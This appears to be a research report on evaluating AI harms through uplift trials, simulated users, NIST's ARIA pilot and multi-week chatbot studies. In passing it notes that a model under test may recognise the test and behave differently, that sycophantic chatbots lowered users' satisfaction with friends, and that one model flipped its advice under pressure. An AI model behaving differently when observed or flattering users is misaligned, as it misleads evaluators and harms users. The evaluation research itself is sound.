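Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill, and used the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others. It predicted that AI would make success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

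The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. It also describes a typical single task, not the whole sequence. Even so, an assessor can use the interval more easily than a verdict of "not significant". It offers some reassurance to an assessor who would worry only if AI made success five times as likely, but not to one who would worry about a doubling, because 2 lies well inside the interval.

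### What the partial results add

Many participants who never finished still got part of the way. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A difference that large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time if AI had no effect. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

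Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. However, random assignment made only the full groups comparable. If AI affected who gave up, the people who stayed may differ between the groups.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, but these results are not independent, because someone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the fourth and is counted for both. When the researchers allowed for this by comparing how far each person got, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

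The RAND trial provides similar evidence. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each exercise, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with getting started. If that is right, AI may matter most for people who would otherwise give up early. Whether more of them would eventually succeed depends on how long they keep trying, and both trials had a time limit.

A trial of the health chatbot would need partial measures for the same reason. Suppose 2,000 visitors are split evenly into groups with and without the chatbot, and one in 20 needs urgent care. Each group would have about 50 urgent cases. If 45 of the 50 with the chatbot sought care and 40 of the 50 without it did, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the assessor could check whether each of the 1,000 chatbot users mentioned their main symptoms and understood the advice. These checks would show where visitors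 were going wrong, though they would not replace measuring the final outcome.

Detailed records can also correct the explanation for a result. In the Active Site study, 60 people in the AI group ordered materials for one task. The researchers recorded 56 of them as having ordered the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which at first suggested that most novices failed for lack of practical skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that many had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones.

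By this new count, only 29 people had used an approach that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the practical stage from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). Much of the failure happened before that stage, and the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

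A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, but better advice on one part of a task does not guarantee that more people will complete the whole task. No public laboratory trial of this size appears to have used 2026 models yet.

### Difficulties that practitioners report

In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked on studies of biology, hacking, medicine and other subjects. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000. The interviewees described nine kinds of difficulty and suggested remedies.

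| Difficulty | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The study covers only one of many routes to the harm | Share tasks that specialists have judged realistic, and score each step |
| Comparison groups differ from study to study | State which tool or method AI replaces, and agree on standard comparisons |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | Study staged product launches, where some real users get the AI before others |
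| Skill with AI is uneven and rising | Measure it, train everyone, and balance the groups by skill |
| The model changes during the study | Have the developer guarantee a fixed version |
| The comparison group uses AI, or learns from people who have it | Restrict devices, separate the groups, monitor use, and let people confess without penalty |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Keep scorers and analysts blind |
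| Secrecy hides how researchers ran the study | Give fuller details to approved readers |
| Results go out of date | Use shared tasks and fixed reference points for later comparison |

An AI model can change partway through a study, a problem that drug trials seldom face with their treatments. One interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and could no longer access the earlier version. In the Active Site trial, GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and the researchers gave it to everyone in the AI group at once. This kept the comparison with the internet group fair, but the trial then measured the effect of a changing set of models. If only some participants had received the update, people in the same group would have had different treatments. Researchers can avoid the problem by using a fixed version, but only if the developer agrees to provide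 one.

If people in the comparison group secretly use AI, it will look less useful than it is. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, but 30% of the comparison group secretly use it. That group's success rate rises to 13%, so AI appears to multiply success by about 1.5 instead of 2. At the end of the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. Others may have used AI without admitting it, although the laptops blocked it during sessions.

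Differences in participants' skill matter even when random assignment balances them between the groups. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first, but much more after six months of practice. A trial can therefore be accurate about today's users and still underestimate what the same model will let people do in a few years. Another interviewee complained that readers often confuse what people can do with a model now with what they will be able to do with it later. The longer-term question matters more for a model with public weights, because the developer cannot withdraw it.

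Participants almost always know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. A comparison group that feels deprived may lose motivation, which would make AI seem more beneficial than it is. However, both groups in this trial reported similar effort and frustration.

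An assessor can avoid this problem by comparing two versions of the same system. Visitors to the health chatbot would not know whether the version with a list of danger signs was the old one or the new one.

The interviews give a good account of what goes wrong, but they did not test the remedies. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the problems developers face in their own unpublished studies may be different.

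### When people refuse to work without AI

Participants in software development experiments have already been reluctant to join the comparison group, which works without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described two experiments in which experienced programmers listed real tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and recorded how long each task took.

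In the first experiment, run in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed this. The second experiment covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first experiment, and an estimated 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both confidence intervals included zero change.

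METR considers these later figures unreliable because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people who disliked the conditions.

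Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and doesn't affect the other five, saving 40% of the total time. If the programmer submits only one of the tasks that AI speeds up, along with the five that it doesn't, the measured saving is 8 hours out of 60, or 13%. Random assignment allows a fair estimate of the saving on the six submitted tasks, but it cannot correct for the four tasks the programmer left out.

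Time was also becoming harder to measure. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent completed a task, so it was unclear how many hours to count. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

Its options include paying more for shorter and more intensive experiments, setting everyone the same task, and assigning each programmer to work either with or without AI throughout. The last option would stop programmers from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but it might deter even more of those who refuse to work without AI.

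METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried another solution, a pilot in which everyone had AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids the refusals and can show a developer how much a new model adds to what people can already do, but not how much AI adds in total. If each new model adds a little, a series of these comparisons could make every release look acceptable while the total effect became large.

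### Rich description or a causal estimate

Researchers also disagree about what uplift studies are for. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that these studies should not focus on statistical tests. They gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, a three-day biology task. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

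That difference is weak evidence by itself that AI helped. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without AI, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how AI changes what people do.

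While designing the study, the researchers noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could see and speak, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. AI might therefore fail novices when it instructs them on handling equipment, and developers might also be able to block dangerous help at that point. A comparison of success rates would not have revealed either possibility.

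Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing the work into segments and letting every participant attempt each segment, even after failing the previous one. In the Active Site trial, participants had to succeed at one task before trying another, so fewer provided data on the later task.

They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most people can manage anyway leaves little room for improvement. The risk is that the task will also be too hard for people with AI, as happened in the Active Site and RAND trials. A pilot needs to check both that most people can't complete the task without AI and that some people can with it.

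Kelly and colleagues prioritise the causal estimate in their 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI, which include registering the plan, fixing the model version, monitoring for forbidden AI use and reporting effect sizes with their uncertainty. For new claims about what AI does, they want a *p*-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, so that a useless tool would appear to work in 0.5% of trials instead of 5%. By that standard, the better cell-growing results among people who stayed in the Active Site trial (*p* = 0.025) would be only suggestive.

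The stricter threshold protects against reporting an effect that isn't there, but not against treating a dangerous model as harmless, and it makes a real effect harder to confirm with the same number of participants. A safety assessor should therefore pay more attention to the upper end of the confidence interval than to whether a result passes either threshold. Kelly and colleagues say that nobody has yet checked whether following their guidelines produces better studies.

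Variation between people is a weak reason to give up on causal estimates, since random assignment is designed to handle it. The usual remedy is a larger trial, which is expensive. Romero-Severson and colleagues also argued that regulators and designers did not need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. The Amazon study has since used fixed thresholds to decide where a model needed changes before release, so at least one developer does want such an answer.

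Description is still necessary because a causal estimate does not explain the effect it measures. The notebooks and transcripts changed the explanation of the Active Site result but not the result itself. Kelly and colleagues also ask researchers to collect evidence on how an effect comes about, so the two sides differ mainly in whether they would fund description or causal estimates first.

The developer of the health chatbot could start with the cheaper work of watching a dozen visitors use it. This might reveal that several stop reading after the first sentence, before they reach the danger signs. The developer could then move the danger signs to the top and run a randomised trial to test whether more of the visitors who need urgent care get it.

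## Replacing human participants with simulated users

Controlled studies with people are slow and expensive, so some assessors use simulated users, which are language models prompted to act as a person using the system under test. Simulated users cost little, can hold thousands of conversations at once, and can bring the same problem to every new version of a product. However, they behave differently from people, and researchers have begun to measure these differences.

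### How to build a simulated user

A simulated user usually has four parts. For the hypothetical health chatbot, an assessor might write:

- **Persona**: a 58-year-old who takes a blood thinner, worries about wasting doctors' time and writes short messages.
- **Goal**: find out what to take for a headache.
- **Hidden facts**: the headache came on suddenly, but mention this only if asked.
- **Stopping rule**: end the conversation once the chatbot has given clear advice, or after ten messages.

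A program then passes messages between the two models. The chatbot receives the messages but not the simulated user's instructions, so the assessor can check whether the chatbot asks how the headache began. If the simulated user were not instructed to withhold this fact, it would probably volunteer it, and the test would not show whether the chatbot would have asked.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, based a whole assessment on simulated users. The team, led from the MIT Media Lab, tested whether ten models support or undermine users' wellbeing. It used 809 criteria, such as whether a model encourages learners to reason for themselves. Each criterion had three scenarios, and each scenario had a teenage and an adult version, so the number of conversations was

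$$809 \times 3 \times 2 \times 10 = 48{,}540$$

If each conversation took a person ten minutes, participants would need about 8,000 hours to hold them all.

The simulated users also had the hidden aim of making the model fail. In one example, a learner asks the model to choose between a design course and a programming course for them, then adds pressure in the third message by mentioning an enrolment deadline. Conversations lasted at most six exchanges. Another language model then judged whether the behaviour in question had occurred in each conversation.

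The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. Some failures appeared only when the simulated user applied pressure. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra first gave one user a way to weigh a job offer against their current job, but told them to turn the offer down when they became frustrated and demanded an answer.

### What agreement with experts validates

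The judge's verdict matched the majority of expert reviewers in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Agreement by chance would have been about 50%, so the judge achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance, a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

$$\frac{83.3 - 50}{100 - 50} = 0.667$$

Nineteen outside experts took part, but several people rated the same conversation for only four of the 809 criteria. A majority verdict requires that overlap, so the figure probably comes from about 36 conversations. On those four criteria, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, so some of the criteria may have no clear right answer for a judge to match.

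The agreement is evidence that the judge assesses transcripts much as experts do, but not that a real person would have written the simulated user's messages or that the model's behaviour would harm that person. In a separate check, the team's own experts rated 81.4% of 86 sampled conversations as somewhat or very realistic, though realistic conversations can still be rare.

The same experts judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 70.9% of the sample. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their scenarios stress tests and warn against treating the failure rates as frequencies in ordinary use. The 53.1% result therefore doesn't mean that people encounter harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations.

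### Comparisons with people

Three studies in 2026 gave people and simulated users the same tasks. Two used τ-bench, a test in which a customer asks an AI agent to do things like return an order or change a flight. A program scores the agent by checking whether it made the right changes to a database and, where required, gave the customer the right information.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. Over 115 shopping tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An assessor who used only one model as the customer could mistake a difference of about nine percentage points caused by the simulated customer for a difference between agents.

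They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, to attempt four tasks each. The tasks came from a set of 18, grouped into six difficulty levels by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. Success rates in those runs ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

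Those averages are close, but the results differed more when tasks were grouped by how often the agent had succeeded with the simulated customer. On tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The average gap across the groups was 15.1 percentage points. Part of this gap may be chance, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row through bad luck will probably do better on the next attempt, whoever the customer is.

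Chance is a weaker explanation for the differences between groups, since everyone's tasks came from the same set. The average gap was 11.7 points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6% for the first. Among people aged 18 to 34, the simulation fitted Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English equally poorly, with a gap of 18.9 points for both.

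*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 shopping and airline tasks. Three people attempted each task, which made it possible to compare groups of people with each other. The paper's index combines behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent, and a score of 100 means a perfect match with people. Groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

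The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human participants and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, as scored by a program. Participants often disagreed with the program, judging 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes.

Simulators matched people better on some parts of the index than on others. GPT-4o's results differed from people's by 9.6 points on average across levels of difficulty, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. But its conversational style was very different from people's. A simulator can therefore be good enough to estimate success rates on these tasks but not to study how people communicate.

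Neither study measured whether people accept wrong answers. Wang and Hu came closer with their October 2026 replication of the Rel-A.I. game, which used language models as players. Players in the game choose whether to rely on a hidden AI answer. Wang and Hu compared the models' results with 15 published human reliance rates, covering five subjects and three levels of expressed confidence.

The best simulator, Mistral Small, missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, compared with an expected 3.5 points if researchers repeated the study with new people. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points.

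Depending on the model, an assessor using simulated users could badly underestimate or overestimate how much people rely on an AI system's answers. People relied on confidently worded law answers 83.3% of the time, but one large model, Qwen 72B, did so only 1.8% of the time. In a different version of the test, a smaller model, Phi 3.5 mini, relied on hesitant mathematics answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 14.6% for people. Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 might do better. That would need testing, because Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

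### Why simulated users make systems look better

The simulated customers were usually more cooperative than real ones. Zhou and colleagues counted how often certain features appeared in each customer's messages:

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

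Simulated customers also tended to give more information at once. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated one gives a full name, email address, order number and date, so the agent never has to ask for them. When something goes wrong, simulated customers are more likely to politely suggest another approach, while real ones are more likely to complain.

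Replacing people with simulated users affects why an agent fails as well as how often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was more often the source of the problem. A developer who tested only with simulated customers might improve the agent's use of the database and neglect the misunderstandings that cause more of the real failures.

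Simulated users also resemble one another too closely. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares 5,000 real coding conversations with conversations in which 24 simulators pursued the same goals. It sorts the conversations into 500 types of user behaviour and measures the difference in how often each type occurs, on a scale where 0 means identical. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. The gap was larger for writing tasks. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were similarly uniform.

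One likely cause is the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that the assistant's manner persists even when a prompt gives the model another persona. It recommends building simulated users from models that have not had this training.

Uniformity among simulated users is dangerous in a safety assessment because it can hide the people most at risk. In the earlier invented example, users acted on 10% of wrong answers on average, but a hundred very trusting people faced most of the danger. A thousand simulated users who each acted on 10% of wrong answers would match that average without representing those hundred people.

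Writing more varied personas, the obvious remedy, has had mixed results. Using eight different personas nearly halved Phi 3.5 mini's average error in the reliance game, from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but raised its error on the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

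Data from real users seems to help more. In *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), simulators given traits drawn from real conversations came much closer to real users than those given ready-made personas, which still fell into similar patterns. *ChatBench* trained a simulator on conversations between people and AI. This raised the correlation between the simulator's estimates of people's accuracy with AI and their actual accuracy by more than 20 points on new questions. Mehri and colleagues also got closer to real users by combining simulators that behaved differently from each other. The first two methods require records of real conversations, which a new product does not yet have.

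### Testing a simulator before using its results

A simulator that matched people in one study may not match them in the next. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) cites a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If the health service used simulated visitors to compare two designs of its page, it might therefore find an improvement that does not exist for real visitors.

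Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploring ideas and choosing which study to run, but not as the only evidence for a claim about people. In a safety assessment, the evidence needed from human participants depends on the claim.

| Claim | What simulation can contribute | What is needed from people |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can fail in this way | A conversation in which it fails | Experts' opinion on whether a visitor might write such messages |
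| The new version is safer than the old one | A comparison over many tasks | The same ranking on a smaller set of tasks |
| 60% of visitors will mention a key symptom | A rough figure to correct | Results from a sample of visitors |
| Some visitors are at much higher risk | Ideas about whom to study | Measurements of those visitors |

Simulation is most useful for the first claim because one convincing failure is enough, even if the user is unusual. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, particularly if the simulated users were cooperative. The model under test may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to reduce but could not rule out.

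For the other claims, an assessor can test the simulator as follows:

1. Write down the claim and how large an error would change the decision.
2. Have people attempt some of the simulated tasks with the same version of the system. Include easy and hard tasks, and every user group that the claim covers.
3. Compare outcomes, behaviour and ratings separately, and for each group. Compare two samples of people with each other as well, to see how much difference to expect by chance.
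4. If the simulator needs adjusting, use some of the human conversations to adjust it and keep the rest for testing it.
5. Repeat the simulation with a different model playing the user, and report both results.

Most of these steps follow recommendations from Zhou and colleagues, who do not ask researchers to repeat every simulated task with people. If different simulators agree, the result does not depend on one model, but the simulators may share the same faults, so their agreement cannot replace the comparison with people.

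### Correcting a simulated result

Suppose the health service wants to know what share of visitors with a sudden headache would tell the chatbot that it came on suddenly. It chooses 200 recent callers to its phone line at random, and each acts out the scenario with the chatbot. The service also builds a simulated user to match each participant's age, first language and experience with chatbots. The 200 pairs might give these results:

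| | Simulated user mentions it | Simulated user does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Person mentions it** | 112 | 10 |
| **Person does not** | 52 | 26 |

In total, 122 people (61%) and 164 simulated users (82%) mentioned the sudden onset, so the simulation overestimated the rate by 21 percentage points. The service then builds 10,000 more simulated users from the records of other callers, and 80% of them mention it. Subtracting the 21-point error gives a corrected estimate of 59%.

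The 95% margin of error is about seven points either way, nearly all of it because there were only 200 people. The human results alone give 61%, with a slightly smaller margin. The correction removed the simulation's bias, but the 10,000 extra conversations did not make the estimate more precise than the human sample alone, because the simulated users differed from their human counterparts in 62 of the 200 pairs.

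A better method gives the simulation a weight, *w*, that depends on how well it predicts individual people:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human result} + w \times (\text{large simulated result} - \text{matched simulated result})$$

A weight of 1 gives the 59% above, and with a weight of 0 the simulation has no effect. In this example the best weight is about 0.4, so the estimate is 61 + 0.4 × (80 − 82) = 60.2%. This is about as precise as an estimate from 222 people without the simulation, so the service can recruit 22 fewer people.

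Gains in practice have been about as modest. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated the participants of two trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden and Ghana. Models given no data from the trial misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. The study then trained models on a pilot sample and applied a weighted correction of this kind. In Sweden, this helped as much as recruiting up to 15% more participants, or about 250 people on top of 1,657.

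The gain appeared only in Sweden, where a questionnaire had recorded people's attitudes to vaccines. A simple statistical model using four of those questions did almost as well as the language models. An assessor who has such information about users should try the simpler model before running a simulation.

The correction gives a wrong answer if the error in the human sample differs from the error in the population of interest. If all 200 participants spoke standard English, subtracting the 21-point error measured with them could leave a large error for visitors who speak another dialect. The correction can also become wrong when the developer changes the chatbot. A version that asks more questions may get real visitors to mention the missing symptom, which simulated visitors were already volunteering. The service would then have to measure the error again with new participants.

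Correcting the average also does not restore the missing variation between users, and it does little for rare harms. If one visitor in 1,000 makes a fatal mistake, a sample of 200 people has an 82% chance of including no such case. The assessor would then have no human example to compare with the simulation, and could not tell whether the simulated rate was too high or too low.

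## Observing real use over time

A simulated conversation or a short experiment usually covers one session, but people may use an AI system for months. Over that time they find uses nobody planned, form habits, and come to trust the system more or less than they did at first. Some harms take weeks to appear. An assessor can look for these effects in experiments that last several weeks, in records of how people use a product after its release, and in field tests, where people use the system for realistic purposes in realistic conditions.

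People's behaviour over months can differ from what a short experiment suggests. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, an assistant became less persuasive to people who saw its errors. But *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, although they recognised its imperfections. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) offers a possible reason. The people it studied kept using chatbots despite errors because the chatbots made them feel more capable.

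### NIST's pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has combined model-only tests and field tests in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe its pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three harmless tasks, which stood in for more serious risks:

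- **TV Spoilers**: discuss a series without giving away the plot. This stood in for protecting private or dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner**: suggest meals that fit the user's diet and preferences. This stood in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder**: give accurate travel advice. This stood in for the risk that a model confidently states something false.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, a tester sent fixed prompts. The meal planner received eight, starting with a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July and then adding conditions such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people imagined that they had a need, such as planning a meal, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed.

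Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires, and seven annotators labelled a total of 508 conversations from all three kinds of test. Among other things, the annotators judged whether the application had broken its rules by releasing something prohibited or withholding something permitted.

The field test was more natural than a list of prompts but still quite different from real use. Participants imagined a need instead of having one, and they reported how likely they were to cook the meal, not whether they later did. The test therefore measured intentions rather than reliance, and it could not reveal habits or delayed harms.

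### How the index combines the scores

NIST summarised the results in the Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. The index is a tree with individual answers at the bottom, and each level summarises the one below. Under the rules in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), means or medians combine the answers into one score for each of the three kinds of test, and the highest of these becomes the overall score.

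Readers can check this with the scores that NIST (2025) published for one meal planner. In model testing, the annotators' answers to five questions produced scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. Model testing had no users, so 6.30 was also the score for that test. In each of the other two tests, the score is midway between the annotators' and users' scores, apart from rounding.

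| Test of the meal planner | Annotators' score | Users' score | Score for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | None | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |

The overall score is therefore

$$\max(6.30,\ 3.39,\ 2.80) = 6.30$$

The other two published examples follow the same rule. A travel planner's overall score of 2.88 came from red teaming, and a TV application's 4.29 came from field testing.

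Taking the highest score is cautious because a good result in one test cannot hide a bad result in another. But it also meant the field test had no effect on the meal planner's overall score, which would have been 6.30 whether the field score was 0 or 6. A plain average of the three tests would have been 4.16. An assessor who saw only the overall score would not know that the application had done much better with people than with fixed prompts.

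Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for that difference. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble what people really ask. The first cannot be the whole explanation, because the annotators also scored field testing much lower than model testing, with averages of 2.84 and 6.30 on the five questions they answered for both. The third may apply to a scripted prompt that asked for a recipe "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a meal would want.

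Chance may also have contributed, since the high model-testing scores came from small samples. Taking the maximum adds to this effect because it tends to select scores that are too high by chance. If all three tests had a true score of 4 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest measured score would average about 4.8.

The annotators' judgements are another source of uncertainty. Before calibration, which generally means getting annotators to apply a question the same way, they recorded 185 rule violations and 445 cases without one. Afterwards they recorded 49 and 218. The share of violations fell from 29% to 18%, but the number of yes-or-no judgements also fell, from 630 to 267, so the two shares may cover different conversations.

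NIST deferred measuring this uncertainty and propagating it through the index. Until that is done, Greenberg and colleagues consider the method better suited to describing a system than to ranking several. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind.

### What changes over weeks of use

Longer experiments have mostly studied chatbots as companions or personal advisers. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and assigned them at random.

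In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the versions that avoided a relationship, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. But people felt more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. Over the month, they rated their sadness at the end of conversations about 6 points higher with these versions. Sadness rose with all versions, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. A single-session test would have found the initial appeal but not its decline.

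For 23% of participants, attachment grew while liking declined. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would develop this pattern. They used one-sided statistical tests, which make results in the expected direction more likely to count as significant.

The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional health. The confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so this is good evidence that any average effect over a month was small. It does not rule out larger effects on a few vulnerable people, or effects that take longer than a month to appear.

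Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 people who used the chatbot only once. At the end of each study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds that they did so were about twice as high after a month of use as after a single session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this difference is weaker evidence about the effect of repeated use than the comparisons between versions.

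Using a chatbot for weeks can also affect how people feel about each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. One group talked every other day to a sycophantic chatbot, which supported their views. The other groups had a neutral chatbot, a challenging one or no chatbot.

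People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. Their preference for advice from close friends and family over advice from the AI was also 0.37 points smaller. They did not spend less time with other people. These effects are small, and the researchers had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so another study should check that result.

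In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A developer who chose a version by asking people which they preferred after a brief trial could therefore pick the one that makes users less satisfied with their friends.

Even in a randomised trial, some comparisons are only observational. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text or voice and to a type of topic. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use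 instead of resulting from it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused the fall.

Voice users seemed less lonely than text users after adjustment for daily use, but that adjustment weakens the comparison because the assigned version itself affected daily use. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 minutes with the more expressive of two voice versions. Six minutes a day was therefore fairly heavy use for text but typical for that voice version, so comparing people who used each for six minutes partly undoes the random assignment.

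*Tailored to you*, a five-day trial of relationship advice with 992 people, found that repeated use changed people's views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness more than personalisation did. Everyone in the trial used an AI, so the evidence for an effect of repeated use comes from comparing the same people at different times. The researchers also excluded anyone who missed a day. If some people stopped because they disliked the conversations, excluding them would make repeated use look more agreeable than it is.

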